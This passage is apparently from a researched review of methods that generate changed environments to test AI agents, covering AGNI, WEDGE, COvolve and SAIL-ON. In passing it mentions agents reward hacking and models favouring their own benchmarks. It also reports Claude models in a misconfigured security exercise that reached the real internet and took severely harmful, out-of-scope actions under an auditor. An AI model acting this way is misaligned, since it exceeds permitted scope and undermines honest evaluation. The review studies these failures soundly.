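AGNI is adaptive because it chooses changes after observing an agent's behaviour. It targets something that a successful attempt relied on, whereas a fixed list of changes might remove a tool that the agent never uses. AGNI also records rejected proposals and why they were rejected, which helps GPT-5.5 avoid repeating unsuitable ones.

However, AGNI doesn't use the results to look for worse failures. ACCEL would take the altered task with the highest estimated regret, edit it and test the new version, but AGNI stops once a task has passed its checks. It therefore searches less than generators that write each new environment in response to an agent's latest failures. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) hardens terminal tasks over many generations, until leading models' success rates reach zero, but doesn't use the models' failures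 to choose the changes.

AGNI keeps an altered task only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts, which also removes GPT-5.5's own most serious failures. A task that the model solves half the time has a 99.6% chance of meeting this requirement, but one that it solves 5% of the time has only a 34% chance. AGNI discards every task on which GPT-5.5 always fails, even though the adapted solution proves that the task is solvable. Such a task could be like maze B, which the agent never solves. Singh and colleagues don't report how many tasks they lost in this way.

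The loss matters less when testing other models. For them, GPT-5.5 serves as a reference agent, like the antagonist in PAIRED. A task that Mistral-Large-3 always fails can stay in the set if GPT-5.5 sometimes solves it. To test GPT-5.5 thoroughly, a tester could have several other models or a person attempt the tasks it never solves, and keep those that at least one of them completes. GPT-5.4-mini's success with the UTF-16 logs shows that even a weaker model can sometimes provide evidence that a task is solvable.

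The ban on reward hacking makes sense for measuring adaptation, because a cheating attempt could otherwise count as a success. But it also excludes changes that tempt GPT-5.5 to cheat. A tester who wants to know how an agent behaves when its usual method stops working would want to keep and study those changes.

AGNI can build a much wider range of obstacles than a maze generator because GPT-5.5 can rewrite almost anything inside the container. The researchers' instructions to GPT-5.5 suggest many kinds of change, such as replacing a tool, altering permissions or using a different text encoding. The blocked nohup command and the UTF-16 logs are therefore new examples of the kinds of change the researchers had already listed.

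AGNI added a less predictable trap to a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agent has to use Git, a program that tracks versions of files, to recover missing edits to a website, including an updated biography. Git normally asks the user to choose when two versions conflict. AGNI stored a choice to keep the old biography and switched on a feature that reuses earlier choices, so Git put the old text in place and treated the conflict as settled. In one attempt, Kimi-2.6 noticed that the update was missing and restored it. In another, it accepted Git's report and saved the old text. The instructions to GPT-5.5 mention stale files and changes in how tools behave, but not this feature of Git, so the model came up with the specific obstacle itself.

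This is good evidence that a language model can produce obstacles that a test's designers didn't list individually. But GPT-5.5 has to identify an assumption before it can break it, so it may miss assumptions that it makes both as the solver and as the analyst. AGNI also makes one main change per task, before the agent starts, so it doesn't test what happens when several things go wrong together or when a tool changes halfway through. Developers can also read AGNI's published instructions and prepare for the kinds of change they describe, which isn't possible when outside testers keep their obstacles secret.

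### Newer models and AdaExploreBench

The seven models in the AGNI study include none from Anthropic or Google. By October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first and GPT-6 Astra second among models using Terminus 2, each with about 87%. The AGNI study didn't include either of them, or GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are also in the ranking. It also didn't include the newer model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

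The latest models may adapt much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out unfamiliar environments. OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-6 Astra's run, so the comparison isn't exact, but the jump is large enough to cast doubt on whether AGNI's average gap applies to current models.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in October, measures whether agents can discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Unlike AGNI, it generates the changes without using any agent's earlier attempts. The study tested eight models, including two newer than those in the AGNI study, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

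Each of AGNI's 256 episodes presents 96 decisions in 12 batches. In one episode, the agent manages a factory's schedule and sees eight numbers for each work order, such as the labour remaining and the trend in the production line's output. It must choose among four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the work elsewhere. A hidden rule based on three of the eight numbers determines how good each action is. Before each batch, the agent can invent test cases and see how well every action would do.

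After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without warning. A different number replaces one of the three relevant ones, and the effect of one of the remaining two reverses. For example, a rising output trend might favour a milder action before the change and a stronger one after it. The agent can detect the change by repeating earlier test cases or noticing that its decisions have started to score badly.

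AdaExploreBench therefore tests whether agents abandon something they learned earlier in the same session. AGNI's agents start each altered task afresh, so the assumptions that mislead them come from training or from the usual behaviour of computers. AdaExploreBench also doesn't discard episodes just because one particular model failed them. But its designers specified both kinds of change in advance, so its new combinations of numbers and rules may not include any kind of obstacle they hadn't considered.

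Wang and colleagues rate decisions on a scale where random choices average 0% and perfect choices score 100%, with partial credit for actions that are nearly the best. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Sol 61.9%, and the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, 8.1%. The six models that had clearly learned something before the change dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it, and none fully recovered by the end of the episode.

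The researchers varied the test for seven of the models, leaving out Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Variation | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The rule never changes | +5.3 points |
| Earlier decisions and their results stay visible | +10.3 points |
| The agent must run test cases before every batch | −1.4 points |

The last result was not statistically significant. Keeping earlier decisions visible, which gave the agent evidence it didn't have to collect itself, helped more than removing the rule change. Requiring more test cases didn't help on average, so the agents probably chose uninformative cases or drew the wrong conclusions from them. GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points when the rule stayed the same, which suggests that its main difficulty was learning a rule in the first place.

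Wang and colleagues also asked agents which numbers mattered and in which direction, once before the change and once at the end. Agents correctly identified 33.5% of the numbers that had entered or left the rule, but only 10.8% of the reversals. In the factory episode, GPT-6 Sol ran two test cases that differed only in the output trend. The results showed that a rising trend now favoured a stronger action, the opposite of what the model had learned. The model still chose the strongest action, the worst of the four choices, for a work order on a line with sharply falling output. At the end of the episode, it reported the old direction.

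## Language models that write new environments from an agent's failures

Some systems go further than AGNI by measuring how an agent performs in a new environment and using the result to decide what to build next. An early example is Eurekaverse, described in *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Eurekaverse had a language model write obstacle courses as program code, instead of varying a few hand-chosen parameters as POET had. A four-legged robot trained on these courses in simulation kept its skills in the real world and performed better than when trained on courses designed by people.

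In October 2026, Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced WEDGE in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*. WEDGE first diagnoses why an agent fails to find an object, such as a bowl or an alarm clock, in a simulated house. The researchers built it for training, but a tester could use the diagnostic step unchanged.

### Finding a weakness that can be measured

The houses come from ProcTHOR, a simulator that generates rooms and furniture and lets a program rearrange them. The frozen agent first attempts a diagnostic set of episodes. For each one, the simulator records a fixed list of measurements, such as the number of rooms, the length of the shortest route to the target, and how far along that route the target first comes into view. WEDGE then proceeds in five steps:

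1. **Proposal.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the measurements from 15 successes and 15 failures. It proposes five features that might predict failure, each written as a short Python function.
2. **Validation.** WEDGE computes each feature on the whole diagnostic set and compares the third of episodes with the lowest values to the third with the highest. The agent's success rates must differ by at least 10 points, and by at least 5 points in the same direction on episodes set aside for checking. The feature must also add information to those already accepted.
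3. **Repetition.** If a feature fails, WEDGE discards it and asks for another, using a new sample of successes and failures.
4. **Construction.** WEDGE takes the feature with the largest gap and creates new episodes by moving the target, changing the starting point or generating a new house. It keeps those where the feature falls in a range that gave the agent trouble.
5. **Trial runs.** The agent attempts each new episode five times. WEDGE keeps the episodes that the agent solves two or three times.

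One weakness it found involves the blind-path ratio, the share of the shortest route that the agent must walk before the target comes into view. If the route is 10 metres long and the target appears after 8, the ratio is 0.8. For Uni-NaVid, a navigation model trained on scans of real homes, success rates differed by 37.3 points between the low and high thirds of this ratio. Another agent, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm DD-PPO, had most trouble with targets visible from few places in their room, with a gap of 28.5 points.

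The validation step matters because a language model can offer a plausible explanation for almost any 15 failures. Testing each explanation on every episode removes those that fit the sample by luck. But the test establishes only a correlation. Routes with a long blind stretch probably also pass through more rooms, and the number of rooms crossed also strongly predicted Uni-NaVid's failures. A tester could separate the effect of the blind stretch from that of the room count by moving the target out of sight while keeping the route the same.

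### Training on the new houses

Zhang and colleagues compared WEDGE with two other ways of choosing the same amount of training material. One chose episodes at random, and the other chose episodes that the agent often failed, without asking why. The third agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is a general-purpose model whose weights the researchers couldn't change, so they added one worked example to its instructions instead. The success rates on ProcTHOR houses were:

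| Agent | Before | Random episodes | Hard episodes | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.3% |

The one-round figures are the fairer comparison, since a second round adds more material. After one round, WEDGE's lead over training on hard episodes is 3 points for DD-PPO, or about 46 of 1,550 test episodes. For Gemini, the lead is only about 6 of 300 episodes, which could easily be chance. WEDGE also did better on scans of real homes, which the researchers didn't use for this training. One round raised Uni-NaVid's success rate there from 69.2% to 71.4%, compared with 69.0% after training on hard episodes.

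Gemini's practice results are more relevant to testing. Its main weakness was also the blind-path ratio, and it completed 16% of the episodes that matched this weakness (64 of 400), compared with 41% on the ordinary test houses. The diagnosis therefore led to situations that the agent handles badly. However, it saved only a modest amount of search time. A search without the diagnosis had to try 8,400 candidates instead of 4,200 to collect the same number of difficult target placements for DD-PPO.

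Like AGNI's checks, the trial runs remove the agent's most serious failures. If the agent solves an episode with probability p, the chance of two or three successes in five attempts is

10p²(1 − p)³ + 10p³(1 − p)² = 10[p(1 − p)]².

This chance is ten times the square of the earlier learnability score. It is 62.5% when p is 0.5, about 2% when p is 0.05, and zero when the agent always fails. A tester could keep the episodes with no successes, because WEDGE has already discarded any with no valid route to the target. Some might still be unfair, for example if the object is too hard to recognise.

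WEDGE also has limited ability to find weaknesses that nobody anticipated. Target visibility and the number of rooms crossed were already on the researchers' list of measurements, and the blind-path ratio divides one listed measurement by another. After Gemini's first round of adaptation, its main weakness became small target rooms in large houses, which was also on the list. The search can show which listed conditions matter for a particular agent, and how much, but it can't show that an agent fails in dim light, because the list doesn't include lighting.

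### Environments and policies written as code

In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write both the environments and the policies that act in them, as Python programs. In each round, the model writes several policies for the latest environment, and COvolve keeps the best one. Every policy attempts every environment 100 times, and COvolve uses the results to find the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate. The model then writes several new environments, and COvolve keeps the one where this mixture does worst.

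For example, suppose policy 1 succeeds 90% of the time in environment X and 30% in Y, while policy 2 succeeds 40% of the time in X and 80% in Y. Using policy 1 in 40% of episodes and policy 2 in the rest gives a success rate of 60% in both environments. The environment writer then has to find a situation in which the combination does poorly, and can't win by returning to a problem that an older policy handles.

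COvolve favors environments with low success rates, so an impossible environment would always score best. The researchers therefore supply fixed functions that check each environment. In mazes with keys and locked doors, a search program looks for a way to the goal. In an open arena with obstacles, the check looks for a route wide enough for the agent. In the driving simulator CARLA, the safeguards include limits on where obstacles can go and a program that clears traffic jams. These make a safe drive more likely but don't prove that one exists.

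The researchers tested the policies in a CARLA town that they had not used to develop them. COvolve's mixture succeeded 71% of the time, the latest policy alone 62%, and an equal mixture of all policies 13%. On three standard maze tasks, COvolve's mixture and the latest policy both scored 100%. The evidence that the mixture outperforms the latest policy outside COvolve's own environments therefore comes from one driving test with two runs of the method.

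A tester could reuse COvolve's table of results, with each written policy serving as a reference agent made for one particular environment.

### Matching difficulty to the agent

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, use much less information about failures. Their generator is a language model that writes tasks for another language model, such as calling software tools, answering questions or planning a trip. Each task comes with instructions and a way of grading the result, such as a reference answer or a checking program. If the agent solves k of n variations of a task, its success rate is p = k/n and the generator's reward is

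exp(−β(p − 0.5)²),

where β sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from one half. The generator learns how hard a task was, but gets no explanation of why the agent failed.

Both models start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Training raised the agent's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0% to 53.6%. Most of the gain came from two of them. On one of these, a set of household tasks described in text called ALFWorld, the score rose from 14.2% to 54.5%. GenEnv also slightly outperformed training on 3.3 times as much synthetic data from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a validation score of 0.458 compared with 0.438.

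GenEnv's benefit may depend on how the agent uses the new tasks. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GenEnv's environments to extract written advice for a model whose weights stayed fixed. The model scored 62.6% on ALFWorld with this advice, compared with 62.4% with advice from the original environments.

Huang and colleagues propose leaving the original environment and its human-written grader unchanged. Their language model reads an agent's successes and failures, diagnoses a weakness, and writes a layer of code around the environment. In a task to put a clean mug on a desk, this layer can first hide the mug in a drawer. It does this using the environment's ordinary actions, so the new starting position could arise in the original environment. Other layers block certain actions or shorten what the agent sees, which can make a task impossible. To check for this, the system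 runs the agent again and treats frequent timeouts or a success rate of zero as warning signs. Advice from these environments raised the score on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 61.4% to 70.4%.

### Levels inside a learned world model

A generator can also work without a programmed simulator. A world model uses neural networks trained on recordings to predict what happens after each action. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained one for each of seven video games, using a million recorded steps from 200 levels per game. One network generates the next image, and another predicts the reward and whether the game has ended. The agent then trains entirely on the gameplay these networks generate.

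In their method, IMAC, a level consists of a starting point from the recordings and a number of steps to imagine. IMAC selects levels much as PLR does, replaying those where the agent's results were better than it predicted. It doesn't check whether a level can be solved. When the researchers tested the agents on new levels of the real games, those trained with IMAC had higher average returns than those trained with random selection in all seven games. The average return was 5.78 with IMAC and 4.11 with random selection in the platform game Jumper, and 5.41 and 4.62 in a maze game.

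These results show that imagined levels can teach skills that work in the real game, but their range as tests is limited. Every attempt starts from a recorded situation, and Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the scenarios depends on the variety of the recordings. In the experiments with variable lengths, attempts lasted between 5 and 22 steps, so such tests would miss a mistake whose consequences appear after 50 steps.

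### How far code widens the search

Writing environments as program code seems to remove the limits of a hand-made design space, because a program can introduce new objects and rules. In COvolve's driving experiment, GPT-5.2 added obstacles that weren't in the researchers' instructions: parked cars that narrowed the lane, cars ahead that braked at intervals, and virtual gates beyond the stop lines that penalised drivers for accelerating too early.

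A human tester would probably have thought of parked cars and sudden braking. The virtual gates are more surprising, but real roads don't have them, so failing at one would be weak evidence of bad driving.

The instructions also rule out many programs that could be written in Python. In the arena, GPT-5.2 may not add keys, doors or colours. In CARLA, it may not add buses or trucks, and it may make only one structural change at a time. Its proposals within those rules depend on its knowledge. When Sygkounas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the older GPT-4.1, it wrote simpler environments. The much stronger models of late 2026 might therefore propose more unusual ones.

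Switching to a better generator helps less with checking. COvolve's maze checker handles walls, keys and doors. If the model added a door that locks behind the agent, the checker might treat it as an ordinary door and approve a maze that traps every agent. A stricter checker could reject any level containing an object it has no rules for, but it would then discard the most original levels. Each new kind of obstacle needs either a checker that handles it or a reference agent that gets past it.

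### When the generator and the agent share a model

GenEnv's generator and agent start as the same model, and EnvHarness uses one model for both roles in each experiment. The generator may therefore overlook the same obstacles as the agent, a risk also present in AGNI, where GPT-5.5 has two roles.

Research on machine-written benchmarks gives some support to this concern. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models write texts in less widely used languages, translate one another's texts into English, and grade the translations. On average, each model's benchmark ranked that model first. When a separate scoring program graded the translations, the models' average advantage on their own texts fell from 0.26–0.55 of a place in the ranking to 0.09–0.24, so part of the advantage came from the grading. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models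 can favour themselves when they generate benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues found that models were better at translating texts they had written themselves when they had also written a reference translation with each text, apparently because they avoided sentences they couldn't translate well. A generator that must supply a working solution to its own environment, as AGNI's does, could likewise avoid difficult obstacles.

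Reading the agent's work can also mislead a generator. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by language models and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code caught 25%. The models had apparently copied mistakes from the code into the results their tests expected. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models that wrote more effective tests from correct code were also more easily misled by faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. A stronger generator may therefore be no less influenced by the agent's mistakes.

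This is a problem for any method that learns from failures, because the generator has to examine what the agent did. WEDGE reduces the risk by accepting a weakness only if measured success rates support it. The model can still miss the right feature because of a misconception, but WEDGE won't accept a wrong one merely because it sounds convincing.

The experiments on translation and programming are only indirect evidence about environments. They do show that a model can find some of its own weaknesses. Huang and colleagues had four models diagnose their own weaknesses on programming tasks, and all four scored 2.7 to 3.7 points higher than with advice from the original environments. Those gains don't measure how many weaknesses the models missed. A more direct experiment would freeze one agent, have generators built on the same model and on different models search for its failures, and compare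 the failures they found.

### Broken tasks, faulty graders and invented outcomes

A fault in a generated environment can look exactly like a fault in the agent. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks, 50 of which are so broken that no agent can pass them, and the agent fails 2% of the other 950. The tester then sees 69 failures, and 72% of them come from broken tasks, even though only 5% of the tasks are broken. A search that bases new tasks on earlier failures would then produce more broken tasks.

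OpenAI found faulty checks in more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, which shows the same concentration in a suite that people had assembled. Keeping a human-written grader, as EnvHarness does, therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that tests written by language models don't reliably catch faults in code, even when the model receives a plain-language description of what the code should do. A grader built from such tests could pass an agent that had failed, and the search would then abandon a real weakness.

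GenEnv could even reward its generator for producing faulty graders. It counts an attempt as valid if the format is correct and the checker runs without error, which doesn't show that the reference answer is right. If an agent answers every question correctly but half of the reference answers are wrong, its measured success rate is 50% and the generator receives the highest possible reward. The success rate on generated tasks would then be poor evidence about the agent. This doesn't undermine the gains on outside benchmarks, which have their own graders.

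A world model can generate outcomes that would not happen in the real game. It might show the agent falling through a solid platform, or omit a key that the agent has picked up. Huang and colleagues raise the same objection to language models that simulate an environment in text. During IMAC's training, such errors matter only if they harm performance in the real game. A tester, however, would have to repeat the agent's actions from the same starting point in the real game and count a failure only if it happened there too.

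Even a sound environment may lack the intended obstacle. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a map of an agent's path and had it rearrange the furniture to make the room harder. The model sometimes misjudged the effect of a move, such as whether shifting a sofa would narrow a passage, so the researchers showed it the altered room and asked whether the change had worked. WEDGE instead calculates the relevant feature in each new house, which gives firmer evidence because it doesn't rely on a model to assess its own edit.

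## Obstacles devised in secret by independent testers

A language model that generates tests may overlook the same obstacles as the agent it is testing. The main alternative is to have people outside the development team invent changes to the environment and keep them secret until the test. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used this approach in its SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023.

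### How SAIL-ON separated testers from developers

In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA criticised research in which developers test their systems on changes they invented themselves. It therefore planned to fund some teams to build environments and generate novelties, and others to build agents. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme chose six evaluation teams and ten agent teams, with a firewall between them. The test domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, a version of Minecraft and balancing a pole on a cart.

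DARPA defined a novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, concentrates on sudden, unannounced changes that make an agent perform worse and leave it little time to learn. An underwater vehicle, for example, might enter a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers. By the end of the programme, the teams had settled on eight types of novelty, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

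| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses new openings |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes the capturing player's piece |
| Environment | Every piece moves forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
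| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The agent teams knew these types, and DARPA had asked them to help revise the list. They also received a few sample novelties. Only the individual changes were secret, so the teams could prepare for a new rule about captures without knowing what it would be.

### Detection and recovery

In the Monopoly tests described in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025), an agent plays a series of games, and at some point the evaluators introduce a novelty without telling the agent. In a series of 40 games, for instance, the first nine might follow the normal rules and the other 31 the changed ones. The agent has to keep winning and to signal when it detects the change.

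A detection counts as correct if the agent raises an alarm after the change and none before it. A detector can meet this standard by luck. One that ignores the game and raises an alarm at random in 5% of games has a 63% chance of staying silent for the nine games before the change and an 80% chance of raising at least one alarm in the 31 games after it, so it would be correct in about half of all trials. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report in *OpenMIND* that removing a partly random detector from their Angry Birds agent reduced both false alarms and correct detections. SAIL-ON therefore reported false alarms separately.

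To measure recovery, the evaluators compared each agent with a baseline agent that had no means of adapting. If A is the tested agent's performance after the change, and B₀ and B₁ are the baseline's performance before and after it, the two main measures are

reaction = A / B₀ and improvement = A / (A + B₁).

Suppose the baseline wins 60% of games before the change and 20% after it, while the tested agent wins 45% after it. The reaction score is 0.75, so the agent performs worse than the baseline did before the change. The improvement score is 0.69, well above 0.5, the score if both agents performed equally well after the change. Neither score isolates adaptation. An agent that wins 76% of games before the change and 65% after it gets a reaction score of 1.08 even if it never adapts, because it was stronger to begin with.

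### Results in Monopoly

In Monopoly, players roll dice to move around a board, buy properties and charge one another rent. A player who owns every property of one colour can build houses on them and charge much more. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) entered an agent that looks one move ahead and estimates how much money each option will bring. The agent bases this estimate on current rents, dice probabilities and similar values, which it updates when it notices a change.

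Each trial consisted of 100 games against three baseline opponents. An independent evaluator measured the results, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues published them alongside the best result that any other team achieved on each measure:

| Novelty | Detected | Best other team | Games won | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| New classes, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
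| New classes, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| New classes, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attributes, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attributes, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attributes, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

A new class might be a new type of property or action, a changed attribute might be a different rent or mortgage rate, and a change of representation might move properties around the board. The agent was best at detecting changed attributes. Its developers hadn't seen the evaluators' novelties, but they had correctly anticipated that attributes might change and had designed the agent to track them.

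The agent showed a serious weakness in the hard new classes, where it won only 29% of games. Four equally good players would win 25% each. Another team's agent, in effect a reference, won 43%, so at least some of the losses were avoidable.

An agent could cope with a change without detecting it. The Monopoly agent detected the "hard" changes of representation in only a third of trials, yet it won more often than under the normal rules. Holder and colleagues drew the same lesson from the whole programme, because some agents used methods that a particular change didn't affect. They also concluded that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. The Monopoly results illustrate this, since the agent won more often under the "hard" changes of representation than under the "easy" ones.

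### Why novelty depends on the agent and the task

Kejriwal and Thomas give an example of two similar changes with very different effects. On the US Monopoly board, the two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, are both blue. If the evaluators recolour only Boardwalk, its owner can build there immediately, without acquiring Park Place. If they give both properties the same new colour, the game is effectively unchanged. An agent that never builds houses has no reason to play differently in either case.

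Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turn this idea into a definition. Let E be the set of situations that an agent has experienced, and let D(w, w′) measure how much two situations differ for the purposes of the task. A situation w′ is novel if

min D(w, w′) > δ,

where the minimum runs over every w in E and δ is a chosen threshold. In other words, w′ must differ enough from everything the agent has met. Regret then measures whether the novelty matters.

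Boult and colleagues tested an agent that balances a pole on a cart by predicting the effect of each push, and that doesn't adapt. To their surprise, it performed just as well after reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of its pushes, even though these changes made its predictions wrong. It performed worse when a constant sideways force acted on the cart. A tester who had changed only gravity could have wrongly concluded that the agent copes with new physics in general.

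*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. Testers can use this definition to catalogue changes before they have an agent to test, but not to predict which changes will cause trouble. SAIL-ON's evaluators wrote novelties for a domain and used them on several agents, so some novelties were bound to be harmless to some agents. In AGNI, Singh and colleagues produce fewer harmless novelties by deriving each change from an agent's own successful attempts.

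Boult and colleagues also argue that any method of generating novelties must be incomplete, because a defined set of worlds and a list of ways to transform them form a closed world. A design space puts the same limit on any generator, including SAIL-ON's own software. People can extend their software after something surprises them, which a fixed generator can't do. But the argument doesn't show how much a generator will miss in practice. A generator that can write any program for a simulator is also closed in this sense, yet it could produce a great many obstacles that nobody has thought of.

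### What secrecy costs

The Monopoly evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties. If they spread these evenly over three classes and three levels of difficulty, each row of results depends on only about five novelties. An agent that handled all 50 could still fail on up to about 6% of such changes, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that the 50 are a random sample of the changes the agent will meet, which they are not, because people devised them.

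Writing and running such tests also takes money and time. DARPA initially allocated $1.2 million to the team responsible for Monopoly, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), although this also paid for research and software. The programme held three major evaluations in about four years.

A secret novelty is much less useful as a test once developers learn about it. The Monopoly evaluators periodically released small sets of used novelties to help the agent teams improve, then tested the agents on the rest. Each release turned part of the secret library into a fixed test suite, and the evaluators had to write replacements or continue with fewer. If they released nothing, developers would learn that an agent had a weakness but not what it was. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had this problem with the hard new classes, because the evaluators had not told them what those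 novelties were.

Secrecy also makes results harder for other researchers to check, as Holder and colleagues acknowledge. Even with secrecy, Kejriwal and Thomas had to trust the agent teams not to exploit accidental clues in the software, such as a change in how the simulator formats its data.

More ambitious tests would use up novelties faster. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that agents should be antifragile, meaning that they get better at handling adverse events by experiencing them, as an immune system does. To measure this, a tester would have to give one agent a series of fresh novelties and let it remember them. In SAIL-ON, agents started each trial without what they had learned in earlier ones.

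### A simulation with a real internet connection

Independent testers can also overlook a condition. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes security exercises that an outside partner built for testing Claude models. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration by the partner had connected them to the real internet. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the exercise covered. Anthropic says that its own pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

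To produce this condition deliberately, a generator's design space would have needed at least four settings:

- **Truth of the instructions.** The generator must be able to make a statement about the environment false.
- **Network access.** It must be able to open the connection whatever the instructions say, and provide a convincing internet on the other side.
- **Scope.** It must be able to leave out which systems the agent may use.
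- **Solvability.** It must be able to remove every legitimate way to complete the task.

If each of the four settings has two values, there are only 16 combinations, so random selection would soon produce the right one. Thinking of the settings is the hard part. Designers who assume that instructions are always accurate would have no reason to include the first setting.

The usual scoring would also have to change, because most of the adaptive methods avoid impossible tasks, and here the right response is to stop and report the problem. If stopping earns 1 and going outside the permitted scope earns 0, the task has a solution. An agent that goes outside the scope then has a regret of 1, which the search could detect as a failure.

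Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the condition, in which an automated auditor tries to elicit bad behaviour. In one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Automated testing could therefore reproduce the problem once people had identified the condition. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the auditor was deliberately trying to elicit harmful actions. The two newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. A safe generator can't fully reproduce what happened, because its environments remain simulated even when it adds signs that they are real.

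### An experiment to compare the methods

Secret obstacles could show how well other methods of testing work. An experiment would give a fixed suite, random generation and adaptive search the same chance to find an agent's weaknesses, then check their findings against obstacles that outsiders had devised:

1. Developers freeze an agent. Several outside teams write obstacles for it without seeing its failures or the three methods, and show that each obstacle can be overcome.
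2. Each method gets the same budget, which covers the agent's attempts, computing and staff time. Random generation and adaptive search use the same generator.
3. Each method submits a limited number of failures, with the condition that caused each one. The limit matters because a long list of vague findings would match almost anything.
4. The outsiders reveal their obstacles, and the agent attempts each one many times. Only repeated failures count.
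5. Judges who don't know which method produced a finding decide whether it matches a hidden failure. Where possible, they remove the reported condition from the obstacle and check that the agent then succeeds.

A method's score is the share of the agent's failures on the hidden obstacles that it had revealed beforehand. Suppose the agent fails on 40 of 100 obstacles, and the generator could have produced 24 of those 40. The results might be:

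| Method | Revealed, inside the design space | Revealed, outside it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 | 15% |
| Random generation | 10 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 25% |
| Adaptive search | 18 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 45% |

The difference between the last two rows measures the benefit of using the agent's behaviour to choose levels. No search with this generator could score above 60%, however long it ran. The generator's designers would have to widen the design space to do better.

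With 40 failures, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so a reliable comparison would probably need several hundred obstacles, far more than the Monopoly evaluators had. The independent testers should also avoid using the generator's language model for ideas, since they would then tend to miss the same obstacles as the generator, making the search look more thorough than it is.

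Existing studies have carried out parts of this experiment. SAIL-ON had independent testers and hidden obstacles, but it compared agents rather than ways of testing them. The football study compared adaptive search with random search, but judged each method by the failures that method found. The DeepMind study of driving and humanoid agents measured true failure rates with millions of random episodes, but drew those episodes from the same range of conditions that its search covered.

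A small version could use the Monopoly simulator, which is public and comes with a generator that supports hundreds of novelties. The fixed suite could be the novelties that Kejriwal and Thomas demonstrated publicly, such as extra dice and recoloured properties. Random generation and adaptive search could both use the public generator, and the evaluators could score all three methods against whatever remains secret in their library. The same team developed the generator and the library, so the two probably overlap more than they would if outsiders had devised the secret novelties. Random generation and adaptive search would therefore be likely to score too well.
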